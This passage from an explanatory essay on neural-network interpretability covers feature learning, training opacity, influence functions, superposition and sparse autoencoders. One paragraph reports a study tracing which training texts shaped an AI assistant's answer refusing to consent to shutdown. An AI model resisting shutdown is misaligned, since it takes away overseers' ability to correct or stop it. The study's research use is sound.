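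On this account, depth helps only if each intermediate feature has a simple statistical link to the label that is strong enough to stand out from the noise. Dandi and colleagues mathematically solved one model with 100 inputs. In it, a method with fixed features needs on the order of 100 million examples to do better than guessing, while selecting features layer by layer takes on the order of 100,000. They derived the layer-by-layer method for the early stage of training that starts from very small weights, and they offer it as a simplified model of deep learning, not a replacement for backpropagation. It matched or beat early gradient descent at telling photographs of animals from those of vehicles when examples were scarce.

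### Corrections from above

These accounts run from the bottom up, but backpropagation trains all layers at once. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that this matters, because higher layers improve the features of lower ones. Their example is a network that has to learn the function

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the lower part of the network would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a higher layer would reuse it to learn the second, more complicated term. But if the lower part trains alone, it also fits part of that term. It may end up with (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which includes an unwanted contribution from x₃. Once a higher layer learns the complicated term, that part of the error disappears, so the error signals reaching the lower layers no longer reinforce the x₃ contribution, and it fades.

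Allen-Zhu and Li saw something similar in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They trained only its first layer for 80 passes through the data, until it stopped improving, and then trained all the layers together for another 120. Pictures of the first layer's features became even cleaner in the second stage. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that networks whose neurons square their inputs can efficiently learn a class of many-layered functions in this way, using a variant of ordinary training.

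Ren and colleagues note that this example lacks the clean signal their own method requires, so it does not contradict their proof. But it does mean that later layers can partly shape a low-level feature. An edge detector's final weights depend on both the input and what the later layers had already learned to account for.

### A formula for what each layer uses

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula for the result of all this. Let W be the weights of a layer in a trained network, and let g be the list of slopes that shows how the network's output would change if each input to that layer changed slightly. Then

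WᵀW ∝ average of ggᵀ

The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. Its diagonal shows how much each of the layer's inputs affects the output, and the diagonal of WᵀW shows how heavily the layer weights each input. So a layer gives the most weight to the inputs that most affect the output.

The exclusive-or network satisfies the formula. Both hidden neurons weight the two inputs equally, so all four entries of WᵀW are 2. For inputs between the four cases in the table, the two slopes are both 1 or both −1, so all four entries of ggᵀ are 1.

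In practice the match is close but not exact. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect glasses in photographs of faces, the diagonal of WᵀW for the first layer formed a picture of glasses. In four other tasks with faces, such as detecting smiles and neckties, the correlation between the two sides of the formula was at least 0.97 in the first layer. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85.

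Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the formula's right-hand side needs an exponent of 1/L in linear networks with L layers. They also found that no exponent works for a tiny ReLU network that computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with one hidden neuron for each input. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are zero because no neuron uses both inputs, but the average gradient outer product has nonzero off-diagonal entries because both neurons are often active together.

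Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an exact alternative for networks trained with weight decay. When training has settled, the pull of weight decay on each weight exactly balances the slope of the loss. If λ is the strength of the decay, h the layer's inputs and δ its error signals, then

λW = −average of δhᵀ

Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives a formula for WᵀW. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, this formula generally matched the weights better than the earlier one did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases where the earlier formula is almost unrelated to the real weights. They explained that it usually works because the two formulas nearly agree in many settings.

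The earlier formula also led to a way of learning features without backpropagation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started with kernel machines, an older method that predicts a new case's label from its similarity to the training examples. An ordinary kernel machine measures similarity in a fixed way and learns no features. Their recursive feature machine fits a kernel machine, calculates how strongly each input affects its predictions, reweights the inputs accordingly, and repeats these steps several times. It has no hidden layers to pass error signals through.

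In a test by Boix-Adsera and colleagues on 120 tabular datasets, this raised average accuracy from 83.71 to 85.10 percent, and a version using their own formula reached 85.22 percent. Researchers have since used recursive feature machines to monitor and steer AI models, according to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026). A system can therefore learn without backpropagation which properties of its input matter, as long as something measures how those properties affect the output.

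### Features that serve the loss

A property that affects the output gains weight even if a person would consider it irrelevant. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognize whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, and it was right 90.79 percent of the time. But the heaviest weights in its first layer fell on the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy dropped by only 3.66 percent. Replacing the eyes instead cut it by 27.22 percent, to slightly above chance. Perhaps the network relied mainly on the eyes because people who wear lipstick often wear eye makeup too.

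Researchers call features like this shortcuts. In another of their experiments, every picture of a truck had a small gold star in the corner and every picture of a plane had a black one, and the network relied entirely on the stars. They also cite networks that recognized adhesive bandages by the fingers around them, and skin cancers by the marks surgeons had drawn on the skin.

A network may use a shortcut even when a better feature is available. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. Every network they trained used only the digit, and large changes to the photograph made no difference. Larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and combining several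 networks did not change this, but the 2026 paper reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph.

It is hard to tell whether a neuron detects an object or a texture that usually appears with it. Fur is a good sign of a dog, so a neuron that detects fur will look like a dog detector on most photographs. Olah and colleagues note that people lack clear language for this distinction. They also describe other researchers' argument that image networks respond mainly to texture and local detail. Their dog-head circuit is evidence against the strongest version of this view, because it depends on which side of the neck the head is on. But Zeiler and Fergus found a feature map in the fifth layer that was most strongly activated by images that seemed to have little in common. When they visualized what it was responding to, they found it was the grass in the background.

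The amount of training data affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression, in which the best rule is the one that minimizes its own length plus the length of a list correcting its mistakes. With few examples, a simple shortcut gives the shortest total. As the examples multiply, so do the corrections, and a more complex feature becomes worthwhile if it makes fewer mistakes. In the paper's tests on partly synthetic data, networks switched features in the order that this account predicts. More data can also do harm by making it worthwhile to learn complex cues that are unreliable outside the training data. If a shortcut makes no mistakes, as with the digit and the photograph, more examples of the same kind add no corrections, so the photograph never becomes worth using.

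## Can a learned weight be traced back to the examples that set it?

Even a network with a single weight shows why this is hard. The network multiplies its input by the weight, which starts at 0. Two training examples both have an input of 1, but one has a target of 1 and the other a target of 0. The learning rate is 0.5 and the loss is half the squared error, so each step moves the weight halfway toward the current example's target.

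If the example with target 1 comes first, the weight rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.25. If it comes second, the weight stays at 0 and then rises to 0.5. Someone who knows the data, the learning rule and the starting weight still can't work out the final weight without knowing the order of the examples.

More passes through the data don't remove the difference. If the same order repeats, the first run settles at 1/3 and the second at 2/3. With a learning rate of 0.01, they would settle at about 0.497 and 0.503, both close to the best value of 0.5. Small steps nearly remove the effect of order here because there is only one best value. A deep network has many combinations of weights that work about equally well, and early steps can determine which one a run ends up near.

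The order also affects how much each example contributes. Leaving out the example with target 0 would raise the final weight from 0.25 to 0.5 in the first run, but would change nothing in the second. Averaged over both orders, the example lowers the weight by 0.125, which is not its effect in either run. *Position* distinguishes an example's average effect over reshuffled data from its effect in the run that actually took place, and says that researchers often confuse the two.

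If the lender had logged every step, an engineer could replay the training and watch neuron B's weight on debt reach 1.7. But the log would be a long list of small adjustments, each depending on all the other weights at that moment. This step-by-step learning is one proposed source of training-opacity.

### Training as a complex system

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, ask why researchers with full access to the training process still don't understand it. They treat training as a dynamical system, a mathematical description of how a state changes over time. The state is the list of weights, the learning algorithm determines the next state, and the training data are the environment. They then check whether training has three properties that make natural systems hard to understand.

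One is sensitivity to the starting point. A simple model of population growth repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a start of 0.51 leads to 0.530 and a start of 0.52 to 0.996. Scientists can't measure a natural system exactly, so such sensitivity makes it hard to predict the system or confirm a model of it. Engineers know a network's starting weights exactly, but Stein and Raidl argue that engineers still lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to anticipate roughly what a choice will lead to without running the calculation. In one experiment they cite, a network learned when its starting weights were drawn from one bell curve but not when they were drawn from another that differed in a single parameter. The experiment compares two bell curves, so it doesn't show that two draws from the same curve would lead to different results.

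Training also involves feedback, because every update to a weight changes the gradient that determines the next updates. When natural systems involve feedback, scientists often can't find a usable formula for the parts, so they turn to computer simulations that are themselves hard to understand. Machine learning researchers can run the training itself instead of simulating it, but without a workable theory of how the individual weights change, they have to generalize from experiments. Stein and Raidl list the weaknesses of such experiments, including designs that favor the result the researchers want, vaguely defined concepts and statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold.

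The third property is sensitivity to the training data and their order. Networks learning to classify shapes did better or worse depending on when the researchers switched from simple shapes to more varied ones. In another experiment, an invisible change to one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. In biology, dependence on the environment means explanations cover fewer cases. Stein and Raidl leave open whether this also holds for explanations of training, since they know of no study that has tested it.

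Removing any of these properties would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". They suspect that the only realistic way to reduce opacity may be to build interpretable algorithms from the start.

### Exact weights and the broad course of training

Their example of predators and prey suggests a limit to this conclusion. Feedback makes it impractical to write a formula for each animal, but ecologists have a formula for the sizes of the two populations. Stein and Raidl acknowledge this and suggest looking for the right level of detail at which to describe training. Their conclusion is therefore much stronger for individual weights than for the broad course of training.

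For individual weights, the best evidence comes from Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied an image classifier during training, altered the copy slightly, and trained both versions on the same examples in the same order. They measured the loss along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises along that line, the networks have settled in separate regions of low loss. Altering a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause this, although both networks reached similar performance. Reordering the neurons did not remove the rise, which suggests that the networks computed different functions.

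This fills the gap in Stein and Raidl's evidence about starting weights, but the same alterations had far less effect after only 0.5 percent of the training. The two networks also did not drift apart exponentially, contrary to what a simple model of chaos would predict.

Some broad results of training are predictable. According to *Position*, developers can forecast a language model's final loss reasonably well from its size and the amount of computation, though forecasts of particular abilities are less advanced. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging from work on such aggregate quantities. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) exactly describes one special case using only five quantities, but more general networks may need approximations.

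Predicting the loss does not explain an output, so it matters more here whether the internal features are predictable. Researchers test this by training the same design repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and other random choices. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2, an early language model. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in the other versions that consistently responded to the same text. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that universal neurons appear early in training, that more than 80 percent remain universal at later stages, and that removing them markedly raises the loss. The other neurons may still carry shared features, since networks can spread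 the same feature over different combinations of neurons.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied another component of language models, the attention head, which determines how much the processing of each word draws on earlier words. They trained most of their 26 designs 50 times each and matched every head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other network of the same design. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable across networks, and in deeper layers the unstable heads mattered more to the network than their neighbors. The residual stream, the running total that layers read from and add to, was much more stable than the heads. An explanation of one network's middle layers may therefore not apply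 to a second network trained on the same data.

Weight decay made attention heads more alike across seeds in this study, but it made training less stable in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues. The two groups measured different things, so a training method that makes some features recur does not necessarily lead to the same final weights.

### Estimating which examples mattered

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train again without it, which is far too expensive to do for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished network:

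influence = −gᵀH⁻¹s

Here s lists the slopes of the loss on the training example, and g lists the slopes of whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the probability of a certain answer. H, the Hessian, is a table showing how each slope of the average loss changes as each weight changes. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates the effect of adding another copy of the example, and reversing the sign of the result estimates the effect of removing it.

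Suppose the one-weight network is trained on 1,000 examples, half with target 1 and half with target 0, and reaches its best weight, 0.5. For an example with target 1, s is −0.5, while H and g are both 1, so the influence on the output is 0.5. The formula predicts that removing the example would lower the output by 0.0005. Retraining on the other 999 examples would lower it by 0.0005005.

The estimate is good because the network has a single best weight and has reached it. The order of the examples no longer matters at that point, so it doesn't appear in the formula. Neither assumption holds for large networks, so Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a modified formula. It estimates how the weights would shift if the network did better on one example while staying close to its current weights and outputs. They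 expect this to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

They applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the texts that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top two were a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew to stay and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Such results can help distinguish copying from more abstract generalization. But the influence was spread over many texts, so even a perfect ranking might not give a list short enough to explain the answer. The researchers also searched only part of the training data.

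Evidence on the method's reliability is mixed. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that it performed poorly in most settings. They gave three reasons: the approximations introduce errors, it is uncertain whether training had settled, and a change in the weights does not always correspond to a change in behavior.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test on small language models. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and trained a second model on the rest. For test items that the model trained on all the text got right and the second got wrong, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten results came from the removed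 set. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best score on the model trained on the most text was only 30 percent, while a keyword search scored 100 percent. Scores for reflexives were markedly higher on models trained on less text. For facts, the best score was 35 percent.

Not all of the misses are errors, because many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". When the researchers removed the sentences that supported facts, accuracy on those facts fell by less than four percentage points, so the models could often answer correctly without them. A model can learn a fact or a pattern from sentences that never state it, in which case there may be no small set of examples to trace it to.

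Checking attributions by retraining takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a related study of grammar, used about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time for it. The choice of attribution method also matters. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

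### Watching features form

Researchers can also follow features instead of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, credits recent progress to public models that come with snapshots saved during training, such as the Pythia series. A crosscoder learns one list of features for all the snapshots, along with the strength of each feature in each snapshot. Fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each snapshot would mean matching features between the resulting lists, which is error-prone, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains.

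In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to 32 snapshots of two Pythia models. Most features that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of those lasted. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous word arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier research, which found that the induction mechanism depends on the previous-word one. Features that another language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features.

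*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that grammatical features kept developing from detectors of particular words into more abstract ones even after accuracy had leveled off, so measuring accuracy alone would miss this change. Researchers can also track how a mechanism develops once they know its finished form, as they have done with a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

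Snapshots show when a feature appeared, but researchers have to vary the training data to find out which data produced it. *Position* cites an experiment in which the complexity of the training sentences determined whether language models learned hierarchical grammatical rules or surface shortcuts. The experiment traces a behavior to a kind of data, which is often more feasible than tracing a weight to particular examples.

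### What a history adds to a reason

Suppose the lender discovered that neuron B's weight on debt came mostly from loans made during one recession. The refused applicant could argue that those loans are poor evidence about the present, and the lender could retrain the network without them to see whether the decision changed. MYCIN's printouts did not give this kind of background for its tetracycline rule. Even with a full training history, the lender could trace a weight to its examples and still not know whether the weight was sound.

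Tracing the weights back to past loans also couldn't replace an account of the steps of the decision. Another network could arrive at the same sixteen numbers from different loans, or start with them by chance, and it would refuse the applicant through the same calculation. Even if the lender could trace every weight to its source, loan officers would still have no word for what neuron C computes.

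## Why might one neuron respond to unrelated things?

The lender's neuron C is hard to name, but it computes one definite mixture of three quantities. Some neurons in larger networks respond to apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts is another example. Knowing that the language model's neuron was active does little to explain an output, because any of the four kinds of text could have activated it.

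The best-known explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, as overlapping patterns of activity.

### Five features in two numbers

A huge number of features could help a network make predictions, but any one input contains few of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models store information about people whose names presumably come up less than once in a million words. A neuron reserved for one such person would almost never activate. If features that seldom occur together can share neurons, an arrangement called superposition, the network gains a lot of capacity with little drawback.

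Elhage and colleagues tested this on a network that squeezes a list of features, x, into a shorter list, h, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the pattern that represents one feature, and Wᵀh measures how well h matches each pattern. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. Without the ReLU, the network never gains by storing more features than there are numbers in h, so it keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it can store more, as long as the features are rare.

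When the list has five equally important features and h has only two numbers, the patterns form a pentagon. We can draw them as five arrows from a central point, with neighbors 72 degrees apart. Suppose each arrow has length 1 and each feature is either on (1) or off (0). The match between two arrows is then the cosine of the angle between them: 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for arrows 144 degrees apart.

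If only feature 1 is on, its reading is 1. Its neighbors, features 2 and 5, each get a false reading of 0.31, and features 3 and 4 get −0.81. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two positive false readings. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, but slightly longer arrows make up for that. The network can therefore read any one of the five features correctly from two numbers, as long as the others are off.

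The network makes an error when features 1 and 3 are on together. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.31 from each, so its reading is 0.62. Subtracting the threshold of 0.31 leaves a false signal of 0.31. The readings for features 1 and 3 are each 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so the network misses both and registers only feature 2, which is off.

How often this happens depends on how rare the features are. If they occur independently, the chances are as follows:

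| Chance that a given feature is on | None of the five on | Exactly one on | Two or more on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| 5% | 77% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 95% | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Overlap can cause errors only in the cases in the last column. Both neighbors of a given feature are on in one input in 4 in the top row, one in 400 in the middle row and one in 10,000 in the bottom row. A network could instead store two features without overlap and drop the other three, but it would then make an error whenever any of those three was on. If each feature is on in 1 percent of inputs, that happens in about 3 percent of inputs, or 30 times as many as overlap can affect. In the experiments, networks kept only two features when all five were common, and formed the pentagon when each was on 5 percent of the time.

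Someone who looked only at the first number in h would see it rise for features 1, 2 and 5, and might call it polysemantic. The numbers in h are not quite neurons, because they don't pass through a nonlinear function. When Elhage and colleagues added one, some neurons responded to a single feature each, and more neurons responded to several as the features became rarer. They also trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. The straightforward method uses two neurons per input, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 inputs. When the inputs were rare enough, the network handled more than 40, so networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them.

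Many neurons in that network had one main feature that activated them most strongly and other features that activated them weakly. Language models also have neurons like this. These neurons seem to respond to only one feature if a researcher checks only the examples that activate them most strongly.

Real layers have thousands of neurons instead of two. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the interference between any two features can be far weaker than 0.31. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but thought the neat geometry might appear only in their small ones. Their main evidence about real networks was that they contain polysemantic neurons, but such neurons can arise without superposition.

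### Several meanings without superposition

Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each text is one of four equally common kinds, A, B, C or D, and each kind has its own next word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words for the other kinds, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to both A and B, even though no features overlap in this example.

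Researchers have tried to build language models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were not cleanly interpretable. They concluded that forcing activity to be sparse would not make a language model's neurons readable.

A network can also spread each feature over several neurons when it has fewer features than neurons, as the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues could. An analyst can then recover the features by rotating the hidden activity, but this can't work with superposition, because there are more features than dimensions.

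Sometimes the neuron has a single meaning that the observer doesn't recognize. A neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond to both heating and the mixing of two gases, which would seem unrelated to anyone who had never studied thermodynamics. Networks may also represent some features in ways that no sum of patterns captures. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things by accident, since even neurons with random weights can do this.

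### How a sparse autoencoder separates the patterns

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to find the patterns. Sparse autoencoders, like the one Gorton used on curve detectors, try to do this. If x is now a layer's list of neuron activations, the autoencoder approximates it as follows:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a pattern over the neurons, taken from the autoencoder's learned list, and each f is a number that shows how active the pattern is. The autoencoder computes these numbers from x with a single layer of weights and a ReLU. Training adjusts the patterns and the weights to minimize

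(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalizes activity, so most of the numbers end up at zero. The constant λ determines how strong the penalty is.

The pentagon shows why the penalty matters. When only feature 2 is on, h equals pattern 2. But 1.62 times pattern 1 plus 1.62 times pattern 3 gives the same h, so both answers have zero reconstruction error. The penalty is λ × 1 for the correct answer and λ × 3.24 for the other. Minimizing the penalty gives the right answer here because the real features are rare. It gives the wrong answer when features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1, because their sum equals 0.62 times pattern 2, which has a smaller penalty.

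Bricken and colleagues applied this method in 2023 to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion examples of the neurons' activity and mainly studied a set of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the text that activated this feature, and 98 percent where the activation was strong. The feature involved at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matched it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

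A member of the team rated the interpretability of a sample of neurons and features without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Features also recurred in a second model trained from a different random start. The median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

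Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial language models. They extracted up to 34 million features from its middle layer. The features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. Raising or lowering a feature's activation could change the model's behavior in a way that fit the feature's apparent meaning.

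### Trouble with the lists

A researcher has to choose the length of the list, which affects the features it contains. In the one-layer model, a list of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The list of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. A list of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues saw this splitting as useful because a short list could summarize a longer one.

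Splitting can also leave gaps in what a general feature detects. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a case with a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for "lion". The specific feature may keep the general one from activating on "lion". Someone relying on the general feature's label would then wrongly expect it to activate on that word.

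Their main finding is that the list depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activity in the same order and matched up the features. In Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, only 30 percent of 131,000 features appeared in both lists. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 percent of 32,000 did. When they compared nine lists, about 35 percent of the features in a list still appeared in none of the others, and many of those had clear interpretations. Older autoencoders, which use a ReLU and the penalty described above, shared a larger fraction of their features than a newer kind that keeps a fixed number of features active.

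A readable feature may also reflect the text more than anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description picked out the words that activated it. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. Text already consists of rare, distinct items, and a random network may pass that structure on.

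The scores did not capture one difference between the trained and random networks. In later layers, the trained networks' features responded to a wider range of words than the random networks' features, which still responded to only one word or a few. Bricken and colleagues had found much the same when they shuffled their model's weights. Many of the resulting features responded to single words, and the researchers could not make sense of others.

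A sparse autoencoder's good reconstruction of a network's activity is weak evidence that it has found the right features. The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activity built from 3,200 known patterns in 100 dimensions. Each autoencoder could list exactly 3,200 patterns. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activity. But three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the patterns, nearly all of them common, and the best found 43 percent.

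They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Such scores therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

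Every list of features also leaves out part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with a reconstruction from 4,096 features, they kept 79 percent of the layer's contribution to reducing the loss. With 131,072 features, they kept 94.5 percent. They expected each further gain to take more and more features.

The remainder can contain information that matters in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training examples. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activity fitted to labelled examples. It was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly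 worse than the probe on the new tricks. A linear probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new tricks, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

The team made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly reports that adding autoencoder features to standard methods did not consistently improve results on other classification tasks.

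### What defenders reply

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest reply to the charge of instability in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network's activity is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and that inputs combine those features in enough different ways. They prove that any shorter list that still describes the activity exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input.

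The intuition comes from an analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could invent one word for the pair. But they would then need a second word, meaning "without the sidewalk", to describe a tree on its own, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

The theory predicts that a list too short to hold every feature will contain the most common ones, and longer lists will keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn text into numbers, using lists of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the features in lists of about 4,000 had a match in every longer list. The theory also predicts that a broad feature that splits will return once the list has room for both it and its parts. Peng and colleagues found examples in groups of related features for word beginnings, geography and species.

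These results fit some earlier findings. Paulo and Belrose also saw more agreement between shorter lists, and the most frequently active features tended to appear in every run. But the theory applies to lists that come close to the best possible reconstruction, and training may not produce one. In the artificial test, the lists were long enough for every pattern and still missed most of them. So the theory can be right about the features even if existing autoencoders don't find them reliably.

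Bricken and colleagues have a different answer to the worry that features merely reflect the text. An autoencoder is trained only on a layer's activity, not on what later parts of the network do with it. When removing the Arabic feature harms the prediction of Arabic, that is evidence that the network uses the feature. This evidence supports the individual features researchers have tested this way, but not a whole list of features.

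Others defend the method as a practical tool. Paulo and Belrose treat a list of features as one useful way to divide up the activity. Smith and colleagues found autoencoders helpful for spotting flaws in their data, such as formatting that differed between harmful and harmless requests, though they thought simpler methods might also have found these flaws. They also point out that a network may have no basic feature for harmful intent, in which case a correct list would not contain one.

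### What superposition would mean for reasons

Superposition may be the main cause of polysemantic neurons, though researchers challenged this view again in October 2026. If so, a network could have steps that people can understand but can't find in any single neuron, and it would be hard to explain partly because people examine neurons one at a time. The lender's analyst might find no neuron for "heavy debt" but a pattern across 30 neurons that always represents it. An explanation could use the pattern as a step if changing it changed the decision in the expected way.

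Some outputs would still have no good reason behind them. When features 1 and 3 are on together in the pentagon, later layers receive a signal for feature 2. A faithful explanation would be that the network acted on a feature that wasn't there. Elhage and colleagues also found that, as superposition formed, their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to tiny, deliberately chosen changes in the input. Such changes can exploit the interference between features.

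Superposition would also make it hard to list all of a network's features. An engineer who wants to show that a network never uses an applicant's nationality needs to know that the list isn't missing any pattern for nationality. The engineer can't show this with a list that leaves out rare features, even if its entries are clear.

Even a complete list of features would leave the weights hard to interpret. In the pentagon, the connection of 0.31 between neighboring features exists only because their patterns overlap, and it gives no information about how the features are related in the world. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to a general account of a network. Researchers tracing connected features for one input can ignore connections from features that are off. To explain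 how the network behaves on inputs in general, they would have to separate useful connections from side effects of overlap.

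## Are individual neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made famous a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. In October 2026, by then a researcher at the startup Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread this neuron and others like it. He now thinks that most neurons, even in the largest language models, have a meaning that a person can state. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first untangling them with a sparse autoencoder. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

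An OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. But in *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes an observer who said most of the excitement came from people outside interpretability research, while researchers in the field called the essay fine.

### The cat-and-car neuron

In 2020, Olah and colleagues interpreted neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 as responding to an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars. If they are right, its activity means "cat or car", and only the activity of other neurons can show which.

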